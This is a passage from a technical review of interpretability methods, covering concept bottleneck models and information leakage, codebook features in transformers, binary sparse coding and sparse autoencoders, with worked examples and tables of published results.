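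Bottlenecks can also help when the test data differ from the training data. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own kind of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds at test time. The standard network misclassified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% for the joint bottleneck.

Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error because the concept values no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

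Interventions, in which a person corrects the attributes the model predicts, improve accuracy on bird images more in Koh and colleagues' experiments than they would in practice. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, so a person who corrects all 112 effectively tells the model the species.

### When the list is incomplete

Suppose nobody had listed "pale eye". Brewer's blackbird and the crow would then have the same description, a black body and no red patch, and no classifier could separate them using the true concepts. A list is complete if the image x says nothing more about the class y once the concepts c are known, or I(y; x | c) = 0, where I is mutual information. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure completeness as

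C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

If four species are equally common and can always be identified from a photograph, the denominator is 2 bits. If the concepts only sort the species into two pairs, the numerator is 1 bit and C is 0.5.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, cutting the number of concepts from 85 to 9 reduced the accuracy of a bottleneck with binary concepts from 92.3% to 68.2%. Even a linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts reached only 76.2%, while an unrestricted network reached 92.5%.

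The usual fix for the lost accuracy is a residual pathway, which sends extra, unnamed values from the image to the class predictor. The LSTM in Krakovna's hybrids similarly corrected the Markov model's mistakes. The residual pathway can restore the accuracy, but it has two harmful effects.

The first problem is leakage. Nothing prevents the residual pathway from also detecting red wing patches. If it does, the weight on the named concept no longer measures how much red patches matter to the prediction.

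Second, the residual may override an intervention. Suppose a residual unit has learned to switch on for birds that resemble Brewer's blackbird, adding 4 to that species' total, and it switches on for the shadowed photograph. After the person sets "red wing patch" to 1, the red-winged blackbird has a total of 4.65, but Brewer's blackbird has 4.80. The model still gives the wrong answer because the residual unit still adds 4 to Brewer's blackbird. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side channel would prevent clean interventions on a single concept.

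### How information leaks through concept values

A model can leak information about the class through its concept scores even without a residual pathway. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts should not help tell them apart. But the network can encode the class in the scores by giving cats 0.98 for fur and 0.96 for tail, and dogs 0.96 for fur and 0.98 for tail.

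If the class predictor multiplies the difference between the two values by 200, it gets +4 for cats and −4 for dogs, and gives the correct class a probability of 98%. This reduces the task loss from 0.69 to 0.02. The concept loss is only 0.02 higher than if the model predicted 0.98 for both concepts, a negligible increase at λ = 0.01.

Suppose a person sees that a dog has fur and sets "fur" to 1. The difference changes from −0.02 to +0.02, and the model's prediction switches from dog to cat. This happens because the correction, though accurate, erases the class information encoded in the original "fur" value, which the class predictor was using.

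Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that leakage doesn't require joint training. They trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then froze it and trained a second network to predict from the two probabilities whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept values were always zero, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much it resembles a 4, which helps the second network distinguish between the other digits.

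In another of their experiments, the label was positive when at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had named concepts for only two of them. A classifier given the true values of those two concepts can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because the third number decides the label half the time. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, and each of its two concept values predicted the sign of the missing number with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept didn't stop the leakage, because the unit didn't consistently learn that concept and sometimes carried information about the other two.

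These experiments used soft concepts, which are real numbers and can store much more than whether a concept is present. A hard concept is exactly 0 or 1, so it can store at most one bit. Rounding the values for fur and tail gives 1 and 1 for both animals, which removes the code. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same contrast on artificial data whose concepts are uninformative by design, with high accuracy for soft values and close to 50% for hard ones.

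Hard concepts can still leak information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless binary concepts captured more about the digits than expected. Accurate concepts may also depend on the wrong evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced predictions back to the image and found that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in it.

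### Keeping or removing the extra information

Havasi and colleagues combine hard concepts with a residual pathway made of binary variables. A second small network learns to predict the residual from the named concepts. When an explanation must rely on the concepts alone, the model can use this prediction instead of the residual computed from the image. The model also predicts concepts one after another, so it can learn that an animal with fur doesn't have scales. They report that its accuracy is competitive with that of models that leak, and that its concepts and responses to interventions are much more accurate.

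A team led by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga introduced concept embedding models in 2022. The network computes two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability. An intervention corrects a concept by selecting one of the two vectors. Both vectors depend on the image, so they can carry information beyond the named concepts even after every concept has been corrected. Training sets a random quarter of the concepts to their true values, which teaches the class predictor to respond to corrections.

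*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign. It defines task leakage as occurring when a concept's representation has more mutual information with the class than the concept's true label does. In the cat and dog example, the true value of "fur" gives no information about the class, while its soft value gives one full bit. The paper argues that a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs such information to be accurate, and that interventions can still be effective despite leakage if training also minimises the task loss with every concept set to its true value.

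This is a reasonable defence of accuracy and interventions, but people want named concepts for other reasons too. He also argues that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions, whether or not the model leaks. That is less convincing for a hard bottleneck, whose class prediction may be poor but depends only on binary values that a person can see.

### A sparse set of concepts for each image

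A list of 312 bird attributes is too long to read for every photograph. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, give each image its own short list by adding a binary switch for each concept, as in the spike-and-slab and Indian buffet models. Switch m is on with probability

σ(e · w_m),

where e is the image's vector from CLIP (a network trained to match images with captions), w_m is a learned vector and σ is the sigmoid function. The class predictor uses a concept's score only if its switch is on.

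Panousis and Marcos compare these Bernoulli switches with two other ways to get sparsity. An ℓ1 penalty pushes the switches' values towards zero, and an ℓ0 penalty limits how many are on, using softened switches during training. After training, each switch becomes fully on or off depending on how its value compares with a threshold.

They then score each model on three quantities. Sparsity S is the average share of concepts that are off, precision P is the average share of active concepts that people had marked as present in that image, and A is the classification accuracy. Clarity is the harmonic mean,

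Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A).

Clarity is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any one part is low. A model with S = 0.97, P = 0.10 and A = 0.80 has a Clarity of 0.24, although the ordinary average of the three values is 0.62.

The next table shows results on birds with the larger of two CLIP versions. The concept scores come either from a predictor trained on human labels or from CLIP's estimate of how well the image matches the concept's name. The number of active concepts is 312 times the share of concepts that are on.

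| Concept scores | Sparsity method | Accuracy | Active concepts | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Human labels | ℓ1 | 77.3% | 18 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Human labels | ℓ0 | 80.0% | 49 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| CLIP | ℓ1 | 68.8% | 8 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| CLIP | ℓ0 | 83.2% | 51 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The most accurate model is the least readable. It lists about 51 concepts per bird, of which roughly 8 are present. The model with the highest Clarity is 5.7 points less accurate. On a data set of scenes, the gap is 8.7 points (56.4% against 65.1%).

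With the Bernoulli method, replacing human labels with CLIP's estimates reduces precision by two thirds but accuracy by only a point, probably because the pattern of active concepts can encode the species regardless of what the concepts are named. The method has 312 binary switches, and the classification loss that trains them does not measure whether the chosen concepts are present.

An ordinary concept bottleneck had an accuracy of 61.7%, with about 20 active concepts and a precision of 0.65. The paper lists the bottleneck's Clarity as 0.63, but this matches the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy alone. Including sparsity gives 0.71, almost the same as the best sparse model's 0.72. Compared with the bottleneck, the switches raised accuracy by 16 points and shortened the lists of active concepts, but a smaller share of the listed concepts was correct.

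Panousis and Marcos also tested Clarity with 50 people, who each saw the active concepts for 30 images and rated how likely the model was to have classified each image correctly. A model's average rating correlated at 0.97 with its Clarity, 0.94 with its precision and −0.47 with its accuracy. The reported p-values imply that these correlations come from only eight models, too few to show that Clarity predicts the ratings better than precision alone. The ratings also measure how much people trusted a model, not whether they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

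### Updating the residual after a correction

In the blackbird example, the person corrected a concept but the residual still contained the mistake. Marcou and colleagues address this by modelling concepts and residual variables together. For each image, their network outputs a joint Gaussian distribution over logits, one real number per variable. A sigmoid turns each logit into the probability that its variable is 1, and a random draw with that probability sets the variable to 0 or 1. The Gaussian's covariances indicate which variables are likely to be wrong together.

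When someone corrects the concepts, the mean of the residual logits changes to

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c),

where μ_r and μ_c are the original means, z_c holds the corrected concept logits, Σ_cc holds the covariances among the concepts and Σ_rc those between residual and concepts. The covariance of the residual logits becomes Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr, so the correction also reduces uncertainty.

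With one concept and one residual variable, the matrices are single numbers. Suppose "red wing patch" has a mean logit of −1.39 (a probability of 0.20) and the unit for Brewer's blackbird has a mean logit of 2 (0.88). Each logit has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.8.

A corrected logit can't be infinite, so the program uses the 95th percentile of the concept's logits in training. If this is 2.94, a probability of 0.95, the concept's logit has risen by 4.33. The residual's mean becomes 2 − 0.8 × 4.33 = −1.46, a probability of 0.19, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.36. The residual unit is then usually off, and whenever it is off, the classifier predicts red-winged blackbird by a wide margin. If the covariance were zero, the correction wouldn't have changed the residual.

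Training also includes the task loss computed after a program sets all the concepts to their true values and updates the residual, as Espinosa Zarlenga proposed. The table gives accuracy before any intervention, with 20 residual variables in the new model. The stochastic bottleneck is an earlier model with a joint Gaussian but no residual.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
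|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic bottleneck | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

With short concept lists, the residual recovers nearly all the accuracy that the hard bottleneck loses on animals and more than all of it on birds. The animals are a cleaner test of the effect of an incomplete list, because much of the loss on birds comes from recognising concepts wrongly. A linear classifier given the true values of the 22 bird concepts reaches 84.9%, far above the unrestricted network. The two bird columns differ in more than the length of the list, since the unrestricted network's accuracy also differs between them even though it doesn't use concepts.

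Correcting all 22 bird concepts raises the new model's accuracy from 68.2% to more than 90%. With only a few corrections, it does better than the concept embedding model, which matters because a user is unlikely to correct many concepts.

In a harder test, the residual had 500 variables instead of 20. The model trained with the extra term responded to corrections about as well as before, but correcting concepts barely changed the accuracy of the model trained without it. That model still updated its residual with the conditioning formula, so the formula alone can't keep a large residual from overriding a person's corrections.

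One likely reason is that the formula depends on covariance within a single image. Across many images, the residual unit may nearly always be on when "red wing patch" is off. But if the network models its errors about the two as independent for a given image, correcting one doesn't change the other. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The residual variables also remain unnamed. The nine-concept model has 20 of them, and its accuracy is more than 23 points higher than with the concepts alone. The nine concepts therefore explain many predictions only in part. Marcou and colleagues suggest using the covariances to work out what each residual variable represents, but they leave this for later work.

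### What a name guarantees

When people have labelled the training images, a concept's name has a testable meaning. The concept's value should match what people would mark on similar images, and comparing it with held-out labels measures how often it does. Leakage is still possible even when the values match the labels.

Many recent models are trained without human concept labels. Instead, a language model may propose the concepts, and a vision-language model such as CLIP estimates how well each one fits an image. A concept's name is then only the text given to the vision-language model, and there is no guarantee that the concept detects what it names. In tests by Panousis and Marcos, CLIP's estimates of bird attributes had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, so a concept called "red wing" could be active for almost any bird.

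*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with bottlenecks trained on human labels. The table shows the AUC of the concepts against human or known labels. LaBo and LF-CBM use CLIP, and VLG-CBM uses a model that also locates objects in the image.

| Source of the concept labels | Coloured shapes | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full human or known labels | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
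| LaBo | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| LF-CBM | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Labels for 340 examples (VH-CBM) | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The quality of the concepts varies greatly between data sets, and users can't judge it from class accuracy. On faces, LF-CBM predicted the class slightly better than the fully labelled bottleneck (an F1 score of 0.99 against 0.96), even though its concepts were much worse. Users can detect poor concepts only by comparing them with labels they trust.

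The last row shows the fix that Debole and colleagues propose. Experts label a few hundred examples, and a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that predicts similar outputs for similar inputs, extends those labels to images with nearby CLIP vectors. This makes the names much more reliable with little labelling. The concept scores are still real numbers, so they can leak information that the concepts' names don't describe. On birds, this model predicted the species better than the fully labelled bottleneck (0.80 against 0.69), although its concepts were less accurate and its DCI disentanglement score was lower (0.56 against 0.75). CLIP's vectors may be better suited to birds, but some of the advantage could come from leakage.

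## Codebook features

The concept models in the last section need a list of concept names before training, and nobody has such a list for everything a language model represents. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) let training choose the factors and looked for names afterwards. They took transformers that already predicted text and replaced selected vectors in each layer with sums of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned list, called a codebook. They then trained the transformers further to work with these replacements. The replacements are sparse because each sum contains only a few codes, and discrete because each code is either included or not.

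### Replacing a vector with codes

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, a small network, processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the stream. Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks on the attention heads, on the MLP blocks, or on both. They leave the residual stream unquantized because the stream helps deep networks train.

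If a is the original output and c_i is a code, the program computes the cosine similarity

sim(a, c_i) = (a · c_i) / (|a| |c_i|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. It then replaces a with the sum of the k most similar codes. Suppose a = (3, 1) and the codebook has four codes.

| Code | Vector | Similarity to (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.95 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.89 |
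| 3 | (0, 1.5) | 0.32 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.71 |

With k = 2, the network replaces the output with the sum of its two closest codes, (2, 0) + (0.8, 0.8) = (2.8, 0.8). Any other output whose two closest codes are 1 and 2 also becomes (2.8, 0.8), so later layers can't use the differences between these outputs. This is a form of vector quantization, which represents vectors using a finite list. It removes the continuous values that can leak information in a soft concept model, although a combination of codes may still have a meaning that no single code has.

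### Training the codes

Training minimises

L = L_LM + λ L_MSE, with λ = 1.

L_LM is the original language-modelling loss, −Σ log p(x_i | x_<i), where x_i is a token and x_<i is the text before it. L_MSE is the mean squared difference between the codebook's output and its input, which is 0.04 in the example. It limits the length of the codes, which cosine similarity ignores and which could otherwise grow until training became unstable. The program treats the input as a constant when it computes the gradient of L_MSE, so this loss moves the codes towards the network's vectors and doesn't move the vectors themselves.

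Tamkin and colleagues use the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the choice of codes. Only the chosen codes receive gradients. This worked for networks with codebooks in all 24 layers, even though Bengio and colleagues had warned about stacking layers of hard units. The reason may be that the residual stream isn't quantized.

The rest of the network has to adapt to the codes. On Wikipedia text, a 24-layer model with attention codebooks predicted about 46% of tokens correctly when the whole network was trained. Accuracy was 31% when only the codebooks were trained, and 28% when they were trained only to reproduce the original vectors. The codes therefore describe a modified network, and findings about them may not hold for the original.

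### How much information the codes can carry

A codebook with C codes has (C choose k) possible sets of k codes, so it can transmit at most log₂(C choose k) bits per token. Tamkin and colleagues compare this limit with the size of a dense vector.

| Representation | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each | 16,384 |
| 1,024 numbers of 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 100 codes from 10,000 | 804 |
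| 8 codes from 10,000 | 91 |
| 1 code from 10,000 | 14 |

The comparison overstates how much the attention codebooks restrict information. The 24-layer model has vectors of 1,024 numbers, but each of its 16 attention heads has its own codebook and outputs only 64 of those numbers. These take 1,024 bits at 16-bit precision and 256 bits at 4-bit precision. Eight codes therefore carry about a third as much information as the 4-bit version, while 64 codes, another setting in the experiments, can carry about 554 bits, more than twice as much as the 4-bit version.

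With eight codes per head, the whole network can use 24 × 16 × 91, or about 35,000, bits per token. For each token, 3,072 codes are active, far too many to read at once, so a person has to search for the codes relevant to a particular question.

Only attention moves information between tokens, so when the attention heads have codebooks, everything a token's vector contains about the earlier text must have passed through codes. The MLP blocks can turn this information into dense vectors but can't add to it. Codebooks on the MLP blocks alone don't have this effect, because the attention heads can still pass real numbers from one token to another.

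### A machine with 100 states

To test the codes against known factors, Tamkin and colleagues generated sequences from a machine with 100 numbered states. From each state, the machine moves to one of ten others with equal probability. The network receives a sequence such as 18, 00, 39 as single digits, so it must learn which digits belong together and which states may come next. The next table shows the results for a four-layer transformer. The last column gives the share of moves in the transformer's generated sequences that the machine allows. Choosing states at random would give about 10%.

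| Codebooks | Active codes (k) | Codebook size | Loss | Valid moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.179 | 96.8% |
| Attention | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 95.8% |

The loss differs less than the share of valid moves because much of the loss is unavoidable. The next state is random, so even a perfect model would have a loss of about 1.15 per digit.

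Tamkin and colleagues analysed the third model, which has one active code in each codebook. In its last three MLP layers, they found codes that were active on particular states. For example, code 2543 in one layer is active on the "0" of state 40. Other codes were active on a state together with the first digit of the next one. There are 686 such combinations but only 128 neurons per MLP layer, so there aren't enough neurons for each combination to have its own.

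*Codebook Features* compares codes with neurons by precision, the share of activations that fall on the state a code or neuron detects. It sets each neuron's threshold so that the neuron detects the same share of the state's occurrences as the code, then keeps the most precise neuron. Average precision was 97.1% for the codes and 70.5% for the best neurons.

They also swapped the active codes for those of another state and measured how far the predictions moved towards that state's. Across 500 random pairs, swapping the state codes in the MLP layers moved the predictions most of the way to the target's on average. Swapping the codes for a state and digit together made the predictions almost identical to the target's. Swapping codes in only one MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. These results are stronger evidence than the coloured text from the 2016 hybrids,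 because they show that the network uses the codes in a way that matches their labels.

However, this network makes an invalid move more than a third of the time. The model with 128 active codes recovers the accuracy, but the 97.1% figure doesn't apply to it. Its codes could also work in combinations that are harder to name. The attention-only model is accurate with one code per head, but it leaves the MLP outputs dense, and the swaps suggest the MLP layers hold most of the information about the state.

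The codes also become less specific in later layers, where states with similar continuations often share a code. A code labelled "state 40" may therefore represent a prediction shared by several states. Many codes are never active. After training, the last MLP codebook used only 247 of its 10,000 codes, so each choice carried less than 8 bits instead of 14. However, starting with a smaller codebook gave worse accuracy.

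### Accuracy on real text

Tamkin and colleagues also added codebooks to a one-layer, 21-million-parameter model of children's stories and to a 410-million-parameter model that they trained further on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table shows the WikiText results.

| Model | Loss | Next token correct |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |
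| 410M, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, 100 codes per MLP block | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 410M, MLP output in 16 parts with 64 codes each | 2.57 | 48.5% |

With eight codes per head, the codebooks lower the typical probability of the correct token from 9.0% to 6.5%, which cancels the whole benefit of using a 410M model instead of a 160M one. The paper's abstract describes this loss as "only modest degradation in performance". The codebooks also enlarge the model by about 246 million parameters, since there are 384 codebooks of 10,000 codes with 64 numbers each. Even with a fast search for the closest codes, the model generates text at about half its original speed.

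"Modest" is a fairer description of the version with 64 codes per head, which loses a little under half of the benefit but has a much looser bottleneck. The bottleneck is also much looser in the version that splits the MLP output into 16 parts. If each part has its own 10,000 codes, they can carry about 8,900 bits per layer, more than twice as much as a vector of 1,024 four-bit numbers.

Adding codebooks reduced the children's story model's performance less. Its loss was 1.57 after further training without codebooks, 1.66 with eight codes per attention head, and 1.57 with 100 codes on the MLP block.

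### Naming codes and steering with them

Some codes in the WikiText model are active on months after a preposition, names beginning with B, or years after 2000. In the children's story model, a code for fighting can be active on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the network stores information on a neighbouring token and retrieves it later.

Tamkin and colleagues chose codes that seemed to have a simple meaning and wrote text-matching rules for those meanings. The codes matched the rules with an average precision more than 30% higher than that of the best neurons. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure favours the codes, because they wrote the rules after seeing what the codes did. They also say that most codes in the one-layer model were understandable, but that many in the larger models were not.

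For the steering test, the researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some passage, then kept those that seemed to represent a topic. During generation, they switched these codes on at every token, replacing either one or all eight of the active codes in each relevant head. The table shows the percentage of generated Wikipedia-style texts that mention the topic.

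| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

When a video-game code was activated, the model continued a text beginning "The war was fought" as an article about a game. In the children's stories, replacing one code per attention head raised the share of stories mentioning fire from 2.5% to 100% and the share mentioning dragons from 2.5% to 65%.

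The codes clearly influence the topic, but the measure is crude. A text counted as being about video games if it contained "game", and about football if it contained "player" or "league". The percentages don't measure whether the text still makes sense, and the paper notes that the steered children's stories are often incoherent. Replacing all eight codes also makes a head's output the same at every token, so that head can no longer pass on anything about the earlier text. Tamkin and colleagues didn't compare these results with those from adding a topic vector to the original network, so the test doesn't show that discrete codes steer better than dense directions.

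### Binary features for unchanged networks

Later researchers have mostly tried to find discrete features without retraining the language model. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) modifies sparse autoencoders and related networks so that each active feature has a value of exactly 1. Ordinary sparse autoencoders let a feature be active to different degrees, and many features are understandable only when strongly active. Most of the experiments used networks that predict an MLP block's output from its input by adding a few features to a linear function of the input. Because of this residual linear pathway, even the binary version isn't fully discrete.

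To score each feature, Quirke and colleagues had a language model describe it from examples, then use the description to judge where the feature was active in new text. On SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, binary features scored at least as well as graded ones on an unweighted average, but their advantage disappeared when the researchers weighted each feature by how often it was active. Binary features also increased SmolLM2-135M's loss more than graded ones did.

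To see how the two averages can differ, suppose 99 features score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, while one feature scores 0.4 and is active on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.895, but the weighted average is 0.48. The binary networks had a few such features, including one that was active on more than half of all tokens and had no apparent meaning. No graded feature was active on more than 10% of tokens. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information previously stored in weak activations had moved into these very common features.

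On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary features scored higher even on the weighted average, with 0.80 against 0.66 on one test and 0.70 against 0.67 on another. These results come from a single training run, and the paper still advises against binary features for most purposes. A high score can also be misleading. One binary feature had a perfect score for the description "the verb 'search' or its variants", but was inactive on some instances of the word. The scoring compared active examples with random text, which rarely contains such cases.

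*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent very common features directly. Its training loss penalises each feature's entropy across a batch of examples, and also features that vary together. The table compares this method with a sparse autoencoder that keeps the k strongest features, on two Llama 3.2 models. The score is the average share of new examples that a language model judged to fit a feature's description.

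| Model and layer | Features in use, top-k | Features in use, binary | Score, top-k | Score, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 3,531 | 3,012 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 3,179 | 4,675 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 2,702 | 6,120 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 3,234 | 9,308 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

From layer 9 onwards, the binary method finds many more features, but the average feature is harder to describe. Cho and colleagues say that some of the additional features are too complex for a short description, and that the average score becomes competitive after they remove low-scoring features. But removing low-scoring features would raise any method's average. The binary method may find more features partly because it needs several to represent a continuous quantity such as brightness.

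Cho and colleagues also estimate that the 1B model's vectors of 2,048 numbers contain less than 700 bits of entropy. This suggests that a discrete bottleneck could be much smaller than the dense vector without losing much. However, when they compressed and reconstructed the vectors with the same method, the results had cosine similarities of only 0.68 to 0.86 with the originals, so the binary features missed some of the information.

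Other methods fit a codebook to an unchanged model. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) assigns each token's vector to its nearest code and uses that code as a concept to explain the prediction. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) reports that the word "entertainment" received one code in a negative film review and another in a positive one. Of the tokens assigned to the first code, 91% came from negative reviews, and 97% of those assigned to the second came from positive ones. These methods leave the model's accuracy unchanged, but the model can still use information the codes leave out.

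### Quantized concepts at a larger scale

Researchers have used vector quantization in much larger language models, mainly to improve accuracy. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), Liu, Song and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next "concept" as well as the next token. Each concept summarizes several tokens and has no human-given name. In *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), the Intern-NCP Team scaled this design to 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion training tokens.

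The larger model averages the vectors of every four tokens and splits the average into 32 segments, each with its own codebook of 128 codes. Choosing one code per segment would carry 32 × 7 = 224 bits. But when the model predicts the next concept, it gives every code a probability and passes on the weighted average. The 128 weights in a segment add up to 1, so 127 can vary freely, and the predicted concept can vary in up to 32 × 127 = 4,064 of its 4,096 dimensions. The model then adds this concept to the token vectors, which continue to the output without quantization.

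The model in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* finished its first training stage with a loss 0.091 lower than that of OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. Some of this advantage comes from its extra parameters. In a shorter comparison, over 200 billion tokens, it came close to an ordinary model of equal size while using 85% of the computation. Adding the concept-prediction loss improved the result beyond what the extra layers achieved. Predicting quantized concepts can therefore make training more efficient. This doesn't contradict the performance losses that Tamkin and colleagues found, because the NCP network never has to work from a few hard codes.

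Two other designs aim more directly at readability. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) keeps hard codes but uses them for a model's reasoning steps, and trains a decoder to turn the codes back into readable text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds a layer of concepts into the language model and makes it sparse by keeping only the highest-scoring concepts for each prediction. The concepts are not discrete, because their activation probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

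## Sparse autoencoders on trained networks

A sparse autoencoder learns a sparse code for a trained network's representations without changing the network, unlike codebooks, which make a network easier to read by changing how it computes. Researchers run text through the network, record the vector x at one layer for each token, and train the autoencoder to rebuild x from a few active features. The method is based on the superposition hypothesis that a network can represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, because each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are present at a time.

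### Encoder, decoder and loss

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the standard version as

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder gives each feature a strength h_j, and most of the strengths are zero. Each column of W_D is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths. Training minimises

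‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j h_j.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an ℓ1 penalty, pushes weak features to zero. The columns of W_D have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

Suppose x has two numbers, "horror" has the direction (1, 0), and "space" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same two directions, with a bias of −0.5 for each feature. For x = (2, 0), which lies entirely along the horror direction, the strengths are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for horror and 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 for space. The reconstruction is (1.92, 0.56), and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.32 + 0.22 = 0.54. The space feature is active only because its direction overlaps with the horror direction.

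The top-k variant replaces the penalty with a hard limit, keeping the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. With no bias, the strengths in the example are 2 and 1.2, so with k = 1 the program keeps horror and rebuilds x exactly. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold that a feature has to pass to be active. Real autoencoders are much larger than the example. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a language model's vectors of 2,304 numbers. Between 80 and 320 features were active per token.

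### Relation to Bayesian sparse coding

Like a spike-and-slab factor, each feature of a sparse autoencoder is either active or inactive, and an active feature has a real-valued strength.

The loss also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and each strength has an exponential prior with density r exp(−r h). The negative logarithm of prior times likelihood is then, apart from constants,

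‖x − x̂‖² / (2σ²) + r Σ_j h_j.

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the autoencoder's loss with λ = 2σ²r, so the code with the lowest loss is the most probable one under this model. The exponential prior isn't a spike-and-slab prior, because it assigns zero probability to a strength of exactly zero, even though strengths in the most probable code are often zero.

Like the method of Mittal and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder returns one code and no posterior, but it uses its encoder's output instead of searching for the best code as that method does. In the example, the best code is 1.95 for horror and 0 for space, which has a loss of 0.20, while the encoder's code has a loss of 0.54. Training can turn the encoder's weights away from a few overlapping features, but not from thousands when there are more features than dimensions.

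To measure how much this matters, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated vectors of 768 numbers from 3,072 known directions, with about 60 active in each vector. A ReLU autoencoder found the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but it misjudged how active they were. Its estimates of their strengths had an average correlation of only 0.83 with the true strengths. When the researchers kept the decoder and optimised the strengths for each vector separately, the correlation rose to 0.98, and the share of variance explained rose from 66% to 89%.

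### The cost of using the reconstruction

Reading the features doesn't change the network's predictions. Replacing x with the reconstruction x̂ and running the rest of the network from there reduces accuracy, measured as the rise in the network's prediction loss.

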